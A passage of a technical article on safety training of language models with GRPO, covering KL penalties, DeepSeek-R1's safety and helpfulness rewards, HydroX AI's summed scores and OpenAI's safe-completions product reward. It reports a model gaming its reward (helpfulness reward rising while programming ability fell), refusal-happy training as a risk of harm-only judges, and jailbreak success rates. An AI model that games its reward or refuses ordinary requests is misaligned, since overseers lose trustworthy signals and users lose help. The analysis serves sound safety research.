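| KL weight $\beta$ | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2.0% | 0.04% | 1 in 72 billion |
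| 0.2 | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 29% | 15% | 27% |

For groups of two, the reward part is equivalent to RLHF's in this example, so the whole difference comes from the penalty. At $\beta=0.04$, the value Shao and colleagues used, a harmful answer that RLHF would practically eliminate still appears once in 50 attempts, often enough for a persistent user to find it. Larger groups reduce the problem but don't remove it.

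Real training may never get close to these limits. The R1 team used a $\beta$ of only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy had no fixed reference to settle near. The biased gradient may have more effect on how well training works. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of adding a KL penalty while training models on mathematics. GRPO's method was stable, but a penalty with an unbiased gradient gave better results on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data.

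Vojnovic and Yun describe how to correct each difference from RLHF. Multiplying the penalty by $\rho$ restores the intended KL divergence, and dropping the standard deviation restores the ordinary expected reward. DeepSeek has since made both changes, and the version of GRPO in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) has much the same underlying goal as RLHF, though it keeps the group average and the clipping.

### GRPO compared with PPO and DPO

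| | PPO | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training responses | Newly written by the policy | Fixed pairs | Newly written groups |
| Feedback | A score for each response | A winner and a loser | A score for each response |
| Basis of comparison | A value function's prediction | The other response in the pair | The group's average |
| Models in memory | Policy, reference, reward model, value function | Policy, reference | Policy, reference, and a reward model if no rule can do the scoring |

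GRPO and DPO are more alike than they appear in the table. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that when rewards are 0 or 1 and there is no clipping, GRPO's update is a weighted average of comparisons between a successful response and a failed one. DPO's update has the same form with different weights. A group with three safe and five unsafe responses therefore acts like 15 preference pairs.

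This suggests that one GRPO update could also cause likelihood displacement, by pushing probability toward responses outside the group. But if a new kind of harmful response becomes common, the policy will soon generate it during training, and the judge can give it a low score, whereas DPO would need someone to collect new pairs. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved that in an idealized version of GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1, the probability of success settles above the reference model's. In safety training, a response succeeds if the judge labels it safe, so the result offers no protection against harmful responses that the judge misses.

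Shao and colleagues found some direct evidence that new responses help. They compared two versions of a simpler method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers. One version used answers from the starting model, and the other used answers from the current policy. The two did about equally well early in training, but the version using the current policy's answers was clearly better later, when the policy had moved away from its starting point. The experiment covered only mathematics and did not test DPO.

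GRPO's greatest practical advantage for safety may be that it accepts any numerical score. A developer can score helpfulness, harm and needless refusal separately and combine the results, whereas DPO reduces them to a winner and a loser for each pair. Combining several scores within a group creates new problems, however, and GRPO still needs a scorer that works on whatever the policy writes. DPO remains the simpler choice for a developer who has good preference pairs but no reliable judge, or who can't afford to generate thousands of responses.

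### The reward supplies the safety

The reward determines which responses GRPO makes more common, and nothing in GRPO's formulas refers to harm. In the group with three safe responses, swapping the rewards so that unsafe responses get 1 would give the unsafe responses an advantage of +0.77 and the safe ones −1.29. The same algorithm would then train the model to be dangerous.

A judge that checks only for harm can also lead the model to refuse too often. It gives a flat refusal and a careful, useful answer the same score of 1, so GRPO doesn't favor the useful one. If the policy's refusals are more reliably safe than its answers, it may learn to refuse almost all the training prompts and perhaps many harmless requests as well.

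GRPO also depends on what the model already writes. Shao and colleagues found that training made the most common of several sampled answers more likely to be correct, but didn't improve the chance that at least one of them was correct. They concluded that training had mostly made existing good answers more frequent instead of giving the model new abilities. If safety training follows a similar pattern, GRPO can make careful partial answers more frequent only if the model already gives them sometimes.

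The R1 models show that the choice of reward determines whether training targets safety. R1-Zero's rewards covered only correct answers and the required format, so its training had no safety goal. For R1, DeepSeek added a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 preference pairs. Each general prompt belonged to either the safety set or the helpfulness set and got only the matching reward, much like the tagged prompts in Llama 2. The helpfulness reward therefore did not penalize needless refusals of prompts in the safety set. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final reinforcement learning stage, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

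## 2025: the first safety training with GRPO

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and later published a detailed account of its safety training and the results. Two smaller studies followed that year. Researchers at HydroX AI combined four scores into one reward for GRPO, and a university team trained the same models with both GRPO and DPO.

### One preference reward for each prompt

R1's final stage of reinforcement learning mixed reasoning questions with general prompts, each scored for either safety or helpfulness. To train the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had its earlier chat model, DeepSeek-V3, compare the two responses in each pair four times, with their order shuffled. DeepSeek averaged the verdicts and kept only pairs with a clear winner. It also kept the lengths of winners and losers similar overall, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to prefer longer answers. The safety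 reward model instead learned from single responses, labelled under written guidelines.

R1 reasons at length before it gives a final answer. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, so that the scoring would interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model scored the reasoning as well, because harmful content can appear there.

With this design, GRPO compares the responses in a group on safety alone or helpfulness alone, so DeepSeek didn't have to choose weights to combine the two. The balance between them depends on how many prompts of each kind are used in training. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 66,000 helpfulness prompts and 12,000 safety prompts. If DeepSeek used all its prompts equally often and kept the first stage's 32 prompts per step, the 400 steps with preference rewards included only about 1,000 safety prompts. This rough estimate suggests that GRPO had little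 time to change how R1 handled dangerous requests.

### Higher reward, worse programming

DeepSeek kept this phase short because it had observed reward hacking with the helpfulness reward model. The helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, got worse. DeepSeek attributes this to the policy learning to exploit biases in the reward model, so that its responses scored well without being what people wanted.

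This is good evidence that a model can lose ability while its reward rises. It is weaker evidence that exploiting the reward model caused the decline, because training on general helpfulness could erode programming skill even with a perfect reward model. DeepSeek shows no similar curve for the safety reward model, so we can't tell whether R1 also learned to exploit that one. Such exploitation would be harder to notice, because a harmful response that the safety model misses doesn't lower a programming score.

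Judge models rated R1's answers to general requests higher after the final stage. Its score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests. But DeepSeek-V3 had used ArenaHard's judging format to rank the training pairs, so the ArenaHard gain probably overstates the improvement.

### R1's safety results

DeepSeek published no safety scores from before this final stage, so its results show how safe the finished model was but not how much GRPO contributed.

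The most informative test used 1,120 questions that DeepSeek wrote, half in Chinese and half in English, covering 28 categories of risk. GPT-4o labelled each response as safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek then repeated the test with jailbreaks (instructions designed to get around a model's safety training) drawn at random from a collection of 2,232.

| Model | Unsafe, direct questions | Unsafe, with jailbreaks | Refused, direct questions | Refused, with jailbreaks |
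|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 17.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 3.6% | 21.9% |

DeepSeek calls R1's own level of safety moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. The comparison is fair for direct questions, where the two models' unsafe rates differ by about 3 points, but not for jailbreaks, where R1 gave unsafe responses nearly three times as often as GPT-4o.

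Part of this gap may come from filters outside the models, because the figures for other companies' models include any such filters. DeepSeek-V3 is a better comparison because it started from the same base model as R1 and its results in the table are also without a filter. Its unsafe rate with jailbreaks was less than half of R1's. This doesn't mean that GRPO made R1 less safe, because R1 also went through long training on reasoning problems, which may have weakened its refusals or made it better at following a jailbreak's instructions.

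DeepSeek's own service has a filter that looks for risky keywords in the user's message and sends any matching conversation to DeepSeek-V3 for review. The filter cut the unsafe rate with jailbreaks to 4.3%, so most of the service's protection against them came from the filter rather than R1's training. Anyone can download R1 and run it without the filter, and DeepSeek advises developers who run it themselves to add a similar one.

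On six public safety benchmarks, R1 without the filter averaged 85.9 out of 100, compared with 92.2 for GPT-4o. Nearly all of the difference came from HarmBench, where R1 scored 35.0 and GPT-4o 72.7. On the other five, both averaged 96.1. DeepSeek attributes the low HarmBench score to copyright, because R1 wrote out song lyrics on request. Copyright is probably only part of the explanation, since HarmBench also covers other areas. When the evaluation left out R1's reasoning, the score rose to 58.0, so in many cases the unsafe content was apparently only in the reasoning. The safety reward had also covered the reasoning, but evidently hadn't eliminated unsafe content there.

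Nothing in the safety reward favored a useful answer over a flat refusal, yet over-refusal was less of a problem than this design might suggest. R1 refused only 5.6% of DeepSeek's direct questions and scored 95.3 on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that look dangerous. GPT-4o scored 97.3 on the same test. The large share of helpfulness prompts may have kept refusals down, or the safety phase may have been too short to increase them.

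*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an independent test from the month of R1's release, reports less favorable results, with R1 producing ten times as many unsafe responses as OpenAI's o3-mini. Many of R1's unsafe responses contained excessive detail. R1 also gave more unsafe responses than GPT-4o had in an earlier study, although nobody had confirmed the GPT-4o count by hand.

### HydroX AI: four scores in one reward

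*Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, March 2025) described a simpler way to train a model with GRPO toward several goals. The reward was the sum of four scores that a reward model gave each response.

They started with 7,000 adversarial prompts, written to provoke bad behavior, and responses that people had rated from 0 to 1 for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model that reads text but doesn't write it, to predict all four ratings. On held-out examples, its predictions accounted for about 85% of the variation in the ratings.

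All four scores had equal weight. The paper describes the reward both as a sum and as an average, but the choice doesn't affect GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any constant factor. Because the scores are added, high scores for meaningfulness and actionability can make up for a dangerous answer's low safety score.

Li and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on 6,000 of the prompts, generating a group of four responses per prompt. To save memory, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. They left out the KL penalty and read samples of the output to check that the models hadn't drifted too far.

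The table shows average scores before and after training, on the 1,000 prompts that they had kept for evaluation.

| Model size | Politeness | Meaningfulness | Actionability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.48 to 0.59 | 0.61 to 0.65 | 0.53 to 0.66 | 0.42 to 0.70 |
| 7 billion | 0.61 to 0.71 | 0.72 to 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.74 | 0.62 to 0.82 |
| 14 billion | 0.68 to 0.76 | 0.75 to 0.78 | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.67 to 0.85 |

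Every score rose for every model, and safety rose the most. The smallest model gained the most in safety, but it also started with the lowest score.

### The same reward model trained and graded the policy

These scores came from the reward model used to train the policy, and Li and colleagues also used its scores to choose which saved version of each model to keep. The table therefore shows that GRPO raised the reward, but it can't show whether the models became safer or learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, as happened with DeepSeek's helpfulness reward. Exploitation is a greater concern here because the training had no KL penalty.

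An average safety score also doesn't measure how often a model gives harmful responses. A score of 0.85 could mean that nearly every response was slightly imperfect, or that 15% were completely unsafe and the rest were flawless.

The only evidence independent of the reward model is a small human comparison. Three annotators compared responses from the original and trained 7-billion-parameter models to 100 test prompts, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's response in 72% of cases and the original's in 10%, and had no preference in 18%. The difference is clear, but the annotators judged overall preference rather than safety. In one of the paper's two examples, both models refuse to give a recipe for a bomb, and the trained model only adds an explanation and an offer of other help. In the other, the original model discusses ways to defeat facial recognition and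 the trained model declines. An annotator might well prefer the trained model both times, but only the second example shows a gain in safety.

Several of the paper's other claims also have little support. Li and colleagues say in the abstract that they compare GRPO with PPO and DPO, but they trained no model with PPO or DPO and write that a full comparison was beyond their resources. They suspect that PPO would eventually have reached a similar reward. They also say in the abstract that GRPO has a much lower computational cost, but they report no measurements of cost.

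They also report no loss of ability and no sign that the models had become too hesitant. But all the test prompts were adversarial, so the experiment couldn't measure refusals of ordinary requests, and they ran no tests of general knowledge or reasoning. Higher actionability scores are weak evidence against over-refusal, because those scores too came from the reward model.

The paper also has smaller reporting problems. It lists an average score of 0.54 for the original 0.5-billion-parameter model, but the model's four scores average 0.51. The trained version's average should be 0.65, not 0.66. Together, these errors understate the gain as 0.12 instead of 0.14. The length of training is also unclear, which would matter to anyone trying to repeat the experiment. Li and colleagues mention two passes through the data and about 12,000 update steps, but with their stated batches of 32 prompts,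 two passes would take only about 375 steps.

### Does GRPO need only the right ranking?

Li and colleagues argue that GRPO can work with an imperfect reward model as long as it ranks the responses correctly. This is true for groups of two, where only the order matters, but not for their groups of four. Suppose four responses deserve scores of 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 1. The third is above the average of 0.475, so training should make it more likely. A reward model that gives them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1 ranks them correctly, but the third is now below the average of 0.325, so training makes it less likely.

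Their second argument is that comparing responses within a group cancels errors that all the responses share. This holds if the reward model scores every response to a prompt too high by the same amount. The comparison doesn't help if the reward model overrates a particular kind of response, such as a polite answer with dangerous content, and these are the errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

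They also tested whether it helps to predict the four ratings separately. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, they trained a second reward model to predict the combined rating directly, then ran GRPO again. Safety reached 0.72 instead of 0.70, but meaningfulness fell by 0.02 instead of rising by 0.04, and the model refused somewhat more often than necessary. They concluded that separate scores keep the goals in better balance, because the policy loses reward for a response that isn't meaningful.

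This explanation doesn't work, because the combined rating includes meaningfulness too. In both versions, GRPO receives one number for each response, and if both reward models were perfectly accurate, the numbers would be the same. The difference must come from errors in the reward models or from chance, and one run of each version isn't enough to tell which. Separate scores may still help a small reward model learn more accurately. Unlike a single score, they also let a developer see which goal is improving.

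### DPO and GRPO on the same human ratings

Later in 2025, Ali, Zhao and colleagues compared GRPO and DPO directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, a study mainly about whose opinions should shape a model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender, using a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The prompts came from public collections that included *BeaverTails*. A model without safety training had written the responses, sometimes under instructions such as answering as a believer in patriarchy.

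Participants often disagreed, giving different ratings to the same response in about 85% of cases. The odds of a higher toxicity rating were about 18% lower for men than for women, and the odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were about 44% higher for Black participants than for White ones. These differences had a small effect on the trained models. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's.

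How the team handled disagreement had a larger effect. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.242 when trained on every individual rating, but by only 0.158 when trained on the majority's rating for each response. Using every rating also gives DPO more data, which could explain some of the difference. But averaging also leaves only one rating per response, and it reduced toxicity by 0.229, so the more likely problem with majority voting is that it discards information about how strongly people disagree.

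To compare GRPO with DPO, Ali and colleagues trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness. None of the models had effective safety training beforehand. For DPO, the team paired responses, treated the one that people rated higher as preferred, and pooled the pairs for both goals into one dataset. For GRPO, they converted the five-point ratings into rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' responses. It had agreed with two human experts about 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses. Unlike the judge that produced HydroX AI's scores, GPT-4o-mini was not used in training.

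The table shows the average change from the original models. Lower toxicity is better. Emotional awareness is the share of responses the judge rated as emotionally aware.

| Training | Change in toxicity | Change in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, toxicity ratings only | −0.243 | +0.068 |
| DPO, emotional awareness ratings only | −0.146 | +0.083 |
| DPO, both | −0.159 | +0.084 |
| GRPO, both | −0.020 | +0.029 |

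When models were trained for both goals at once, DPO reduced toxicity about eight times as much as GRPO and improved emotional awareness nearly three times as much. Ali and colleagues conclude that DPO is the better method for training on several values at once.

The experiment doesn't support such a general conclusion, mainly because it is unclear how GRPO got its rewards. People had rated a fixed set of responses, but GRPO trains on responses the policy has just generated, which nobody had rated. The paper explains how it converted human ratings to rewards but names no reward model or judge that could have scored the new responses. If each new response received a rating already stored for its prompt, every response in a group could have had the same reward, leaving GRPO nothing to learn from.

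Some evidence suggests that GRPO barely changed the models. The team also tested every model on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. After GRPO, four of the seven models scored the same as before to the first decimal place, and the other three moved by at most 0.2 points. After DPO on the same two goals, scores moved by up to 2.2 points. GRPO's tiny effects on toxicity and emotional awareness suggest that it did very little, though it may instead have preserved general knowledge better than DPO. Ali and colleagues give no group size or number of training steps for GRPO, so it is hard to tell whether they tested it fairly.

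The two goals also conflicted much less than helpfulness and harmlessness often do. Training on emotional awareness alone reduced toxicity almost as much as training on both, and training on toxicity alone made the models more emotionally aware. The experiment is therefore a poor test of how either method handles a real trade-off. It is also a poor test of whether the models help with dangerous requests, because the definition of toxicity covered rudeness, disrespect, threats and attacks on groups of people, so polite instructions for making a weapon could get a toxicity score close to zero.

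A fairer comparison would train one reward model on the ratings and use it to score new responses for GRPO and to rank pairs for DPO. A separate judge could then check both trained models for harmful answers and needless refusals.

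## August 2025: OpenAI multiplies safety by helpfulness

HydroX AI added its four scores together, so a dangerous answer could still score well if it was useful enough. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, so an answer with a safety score of zero gets zero reward, however useful it is. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes this reward as part of a wider change in safety training, from judging whether a request is acceptable to judging whether the answer is.

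### Rule-based rewards, the earlier method

OpenAI had already developed rule-based rewards for GPT-4, according to its short summary of the new work, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted more control than human ratings gave them. When instructions are vague, labelers fall back on their own judgment. In one experiment, some labelers favored replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

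The method assigns each request a target: comply, refuse briefly, or refuse in a more sympathetic way, for example when someone asks about methods of self-harm. Researchers break each target into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response judges the user". A grader model estimates how likely each statement is to be true. These probabilities, and a few others calculated from them, are the features $\phi_i$ in the total reward

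$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{help}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{help}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

This is still a weighted sum, but the team fitted the weights to examples instead of guessing them. For each prompt they generated four responses of known quality, and they penalized the weights whenever a better response didn't score at least one point higher than a worse one. If a good refusal scores 2.0 and a harmful answer scores 2.5, the penalty is $1+2.5-2.0=1.5$. They then used PPO to train the policy on the total reward. The method needed only 518 human-labelled responses, all used to tune the grader's instructions.

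The table shows how often human judges found that the models did not refuse harmless requests. It also shows how often an automatic grader rated the models' responses safe on 790 unsafe prompts from real chatbot conversations.

| Safety training | Harmless requests not refused | Safe responses to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| Human safety ratings | 84.7% | 99.8% |
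| Rule-based rewards | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Rule-based rewards avoided most of the needless refusals that came with human ratings, but about 4% of responses to unsafe prompts were unsafe, compared with 0.2% with human ratings. The headline F1 score, which combines safety and avoidance of over-refusal, was 97.1 for rule-based rewards and 91.7 for human ratings. But the model with no safety training scored 95.8, so F1 is a poor guide to how a model handles dangerous requests.

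Under these rules, the ideal kind of response still depended on the request. For a request in a forbidden category, it was usually a brief apology and a statement that the model couldn't help. A longer reply that offered something safe and useful would not have been ideal.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two prompts about igniting a pyrogen, a material used in fireworks, from a distance. Answering either one requires giving the same electrical figures. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 fully answered the prompt phrased like an engineering exercise but flatly refused the one that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen". The answers would have been equally dangerous, so o3 must have been reacting to the user's apparent intent.

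Requests like this are dual-use because the same information could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. A model that can only comply or refuse has no good option. When given the engineering version of the request, GPT-5 declined to provide the figures, pointed to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behavior. The test is now whether the response would materially lower the barrier to causing harm, rather than whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. A model may now give a broad overview of the methods car thieves use, but not detailed guidance. Intent still matters, because the model should refuse a user who announces a plan to blow up a building even if the information requested would otherwise be allowed.

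### Teaching three kinds of response

Training starts with the supervised fine-tuning procedure from deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 models. Researchers give a reasoning model a prompt along with the relevant safety policy and ask it to consult the policy before answering. They record its reasoning and answer, and a judge model removes the unsafe examples. The new model then trains on the remaining reasoning and answers with the policy removed from the prompts, so it has to learn to recall and apply the policy itself.

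Under deliberative alignment, the model chose between complying and refusing. Safe-completion training gives it three options. If the request is harmless, the model answers it fully. If the topic is restricted but not forbidden, it gives high-level guidance without operational detail. If it can't safely give even partial help, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative.

By the time reinforcement learning begins, the policy should therefore already write some careful partial answers for the reward to strengthen.

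### The product reward

In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores the safety of each response and another scores its helpfulness. The reward for response $i$ is

$$r_i=h_i\,s_i,\qquad 0\le h_i\le 1,\quad 0\le s_i\le 1$$

The safety score $s_i$ is 1 for a response that fully follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline or minor violation. Both models receive only the prompt and the final answer, whereas DeepSeek's safety reward for R1 also covered the reasoning.

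The helpfulness score $h_i$ covers direct and indirect helpfulness. Direct helpfulness is how well the response does what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness is how well it serves the user's wellbeing and underlying goals in other ways, such as by clearly explaining a refusal or offering a workable alternative. A response gets a high score if it does well on either, so an informative refusal can earn a good reward.

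The paper describes a reward but doesn't name the reinforcement learning algorithm used with it. GRPO could use the product of the safety and helpfulness scores like any other score.

Invented scores for three responses to a dual-use request show how it differs from an equal-weight average:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed unsafe answer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
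| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The average can't separate the unsafe answer from the refusal. The product gives both a low score and puts the safe partial answer far ahead. The product can also rank a compromise first when no weighted sum would. In the earlier example of a borderline question, no choice of weights ranked the partial answer with a warning first. Its product is 0.25, compared with 0.18 for both the full answer and the flat refusal.

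### When an unsafe answer still beats a refusal

In the table, the detailed unsafe answer has a higher product than the flat refusal. With these helpfulness scores, that happens whenever the unsafe answer's safety score is above about 0.11.

Whether this matters depends on the policy's other responses. If a developer used the product in GRPO and a group contained all three responses, the unsafe answer would have an advantage of −0.52, the refusal −0.88 and the partial answer +1.40. Training would then make the first two less likely. If the group contained only the unsafe answer and the refusal, their advantages would be +1 and −1, and training would make the unsafe answer more likely. The risk is therefore greatest early in training, or on requests for which the policy hasn't learned a useful safe response.

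Two parts of OpenAI's design reduce this risk. First, a definite violation should get a safety score of 0, which puts it below any refusal that is even slightly helpful. Second, the supervised stage teaches the model to explain its refusals. If such a refusal has a helpfulness score of 0.4, its product is 0.40, well above 0.18. The risk remains when the safety model gives partial credit to a dangerous answer. A borderline score might be fine for a rude joke, but it would be a serious mistake for a working toxin recipe. A developer could avoid the problem with a conditional reward, which counts helpfulness only if the response passes a safety threshold.

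The product also doesn't reproduce the ordering that Zhang and colleagues used for BFPO, which ranks harmful answers lower the more thorough they are. When the safety score is 0, extra helpfulness doesn't change the product. At a safety score of 0.2, raising helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the product from 0.10 to 0.18, unless the safety score drops because the extra detail makes the answer more dangerous.

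### Two comparisons, only one of them controlled

Yuan and colleagues tested two pairs of models. For the first, controlled pair, they used a training setup like that of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, and changed only the safety training. One model learned to refuse and the other learned safe-completions. The second pair was o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5, which also differ in architecture, training data and general ability.

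The evaluation used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, two thirds of which concerned illicit activity. Each model wrote four responses to each prompt. A reasoning model classified each prompt's intent as benign, dual-use or malicious without seeing the responses. Automatic graders labelled each response safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy, and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. The table shows each safe-completion model's results relative to those of its refusal-trained counterpart.

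| Apparent intent | Controlled pair, safety | Controlled pair, helpfulness | GPT-5 against o3, safety | GPT-5 against o3, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Small gain | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | 9 points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | About the same | Gain of more than 1 point | 10 points higher | Much higher |

The controlled comparison supports the main argument for the method. Safety improved on dual-use requests, where a choice between complying and refusing works worst, and the model didn't become less helpful. Safety on malicious requests was about the same overall but declined slightly for those about illicit activity.

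The large gain in helpfulness on malicious requests is less impressive than it looks, because the grading scale gives a flat refusal a 1, a reply that teaches the user about safety a 2, and one that offers useful alternatives a 3. Replacing a flat refusal with a polite redirection therefore adds a point or two almost by definition, and the reward had trained the model to do that. The smaller gains on benign and dual-use requests are better evidence that people got more of the help they wanted. However, these averages also leave out unsafe responses, so they compare the two models on somewhat different sets of answers.

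People who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions. For each pair of models, three to five reviewers judged the responses to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. Their ratings are an important check because the automatic grader and the training reward both relied on OpenAI's written policies.

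The reviewers' safety figures were 90% for GPT-5 and 85% for o3. The controlled models differed by 3 points, so the new safety training could plausibly account for a good part of this 5-point gap. Comparing o3 with GPT-5 can't establish how much, since a more capable model may also be better at recognizing danger and finding a safe way to help.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of multiplying the two scores. The controlled experiment replaced the whole safety-training procedure, including the supervised examples and the reward. To find out whether multiplication helped, OpenAI would have needed a third model trained with the same examples and the same two scores, but with a weighted sum as its reward. Most of the benefit quite possibly came from showing the model good partial answers and giving it credit for indirect help.

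### How bad the remaining failures were

A safe-completion model is supposed to hold back the most dangerous details even when it misjudges a request. To test this, Yuan and colleagues had a reasoning model grade the harmfulness of unsafe responses as negligible, low, moderate or high, without showing it the policy. In both pairs of models, the safe-completion model's unsafe responses were less often graded moderate or high and more often low or negligible. High-harm responses fell most clearly on malicious prompts. Human reviewers also gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer responses from the controlled safe-completion model than from its counterpart, and to half as many from GPT-5 as from o3.

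The shift toward less severe failures also appeared when the team counted all responses, safe and unsafe. Among unsafe responses alone, average severity could fall because a model added many mild failures, even if it prevented no serious ones. The shift is the paper's strongest result for anyone worried about severe misuse, because a harmful-response rate doesn't separate mild violations from severe ones.

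A separate case study used 620 biology prompts. Most dangerous questions in biology are dual-use, since the same laboratory method may help develop a vaccine or a weapon. Some of the prompts only looked dangerous, so the team could also measure over-refusal.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training raised the helpfulness of answers about biology by about half a point and left the rate of unsafe responses the same. GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3, but many other things had also changed between those two models. Of GPT-5's unsafe responses, 3.7% were of high severity and 11.0% of moderate severity, a total of 14.7%, compared with 42.7% for o3.

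OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two more biology tests of the same production models. On prompts from specialists with doctorates who were trying to extract dangerous information, the unsafe rate fell from 17.1% for o3 to 7.9% for GPT-5's reasoning version. On difficult prompts resembling real traffic, it fell from 10.1% to 4.3%. Both tests excluded the separate monitoring system that can block dangerous biology answers. That system was still needed, because the model alone failed on about one in 13 of the specialists' prompts.

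OpenAI was more confident about the cause when it compared GPT-5's faster chat model with GPT-4o, crediting safe-completions for significant gains on illicit requests. The GPT-5 model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although OpenAI judged the sexual exploitation failures to be low in severity. As in the comparison with o3, the two models differed in much more than their safety training.

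### Safe-completions in later models

OpenAI kept the approach. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for GPT-5. By September 2026, the main safety metric in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) was "safe completion rate", the share of difficult prompts on which the model's response and actions stay within policy. The October 2026 reports for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and for GPT-6.1 Terra also have sections on safe completions.

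GPT-6 Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all the difficult safety tests. The gains don't seem to come from refusing more, because OpenAI also reports that Astra was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental warnings. OpenAI plots the two results together as an improvement in the Pareto front. The evaluations now cover both what a model writes and what it does as an agent, such as the actions it takes through connected services.

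These reports show that OpenAI still trains and tests for this behavior, but they don't confirm that the reward is still $h_i s_i$. Astra's gains are also hard to attribute to safe-completions, because OpenAI added new training against jailbreaks and changed other parts of the process. Information about the user has regained some importance, since OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it had flagged as potentially high risk.

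The most recent outside test, described in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), found a weakness in an early version of the model before OpenAI released it on November 17, 2026. With the external biology classifiers turned off, that version rarely refused requests on a test about evading biosecurity screening, although the earlier GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests in the same kind of test. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers would have compensated for the model's failure to refuse.

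## Late 2025 to 2026: how several rewards interfere inside one group

HydroX AI added its scores and OpenAI multiplied them, but in both cases the training algorithm received one number for each response. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from that number and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the response's advantage. In late 2025 and early 2026, two teams proposed calculating a separate advantage for each reward and then adding the advantages. The order of these steps can determine whether training favours a dangerous answer.

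### Adding first or normalizing first

Let $r_{k,i}$ be the score of response $i$ on goal $k$, and let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the average and standard deviation of those scores in the group. The usual method adds first:

$$R_i=\sum_k r_{k,i},\qquad A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

The alternative normalizes first:

$$A_i=\sum_k\frac{r_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Suppose a reward model scores helpfulness from 0 to 10 and a classifier scores safety as 0 or 1. With invented scores for four responses, the two methods give these advantages:

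| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Adding first | Normalizing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed dangerous answer | 8 | 0 | +1.17 | −0.39 |
| Careful, useful answer | 6 | 1 | +0.65 | +1.02 |
| Vague answer | 4 | 1 | −0.39 | +0.13 |
| Flat refusal | 2 | 1 | −1.43 | −0.76 |

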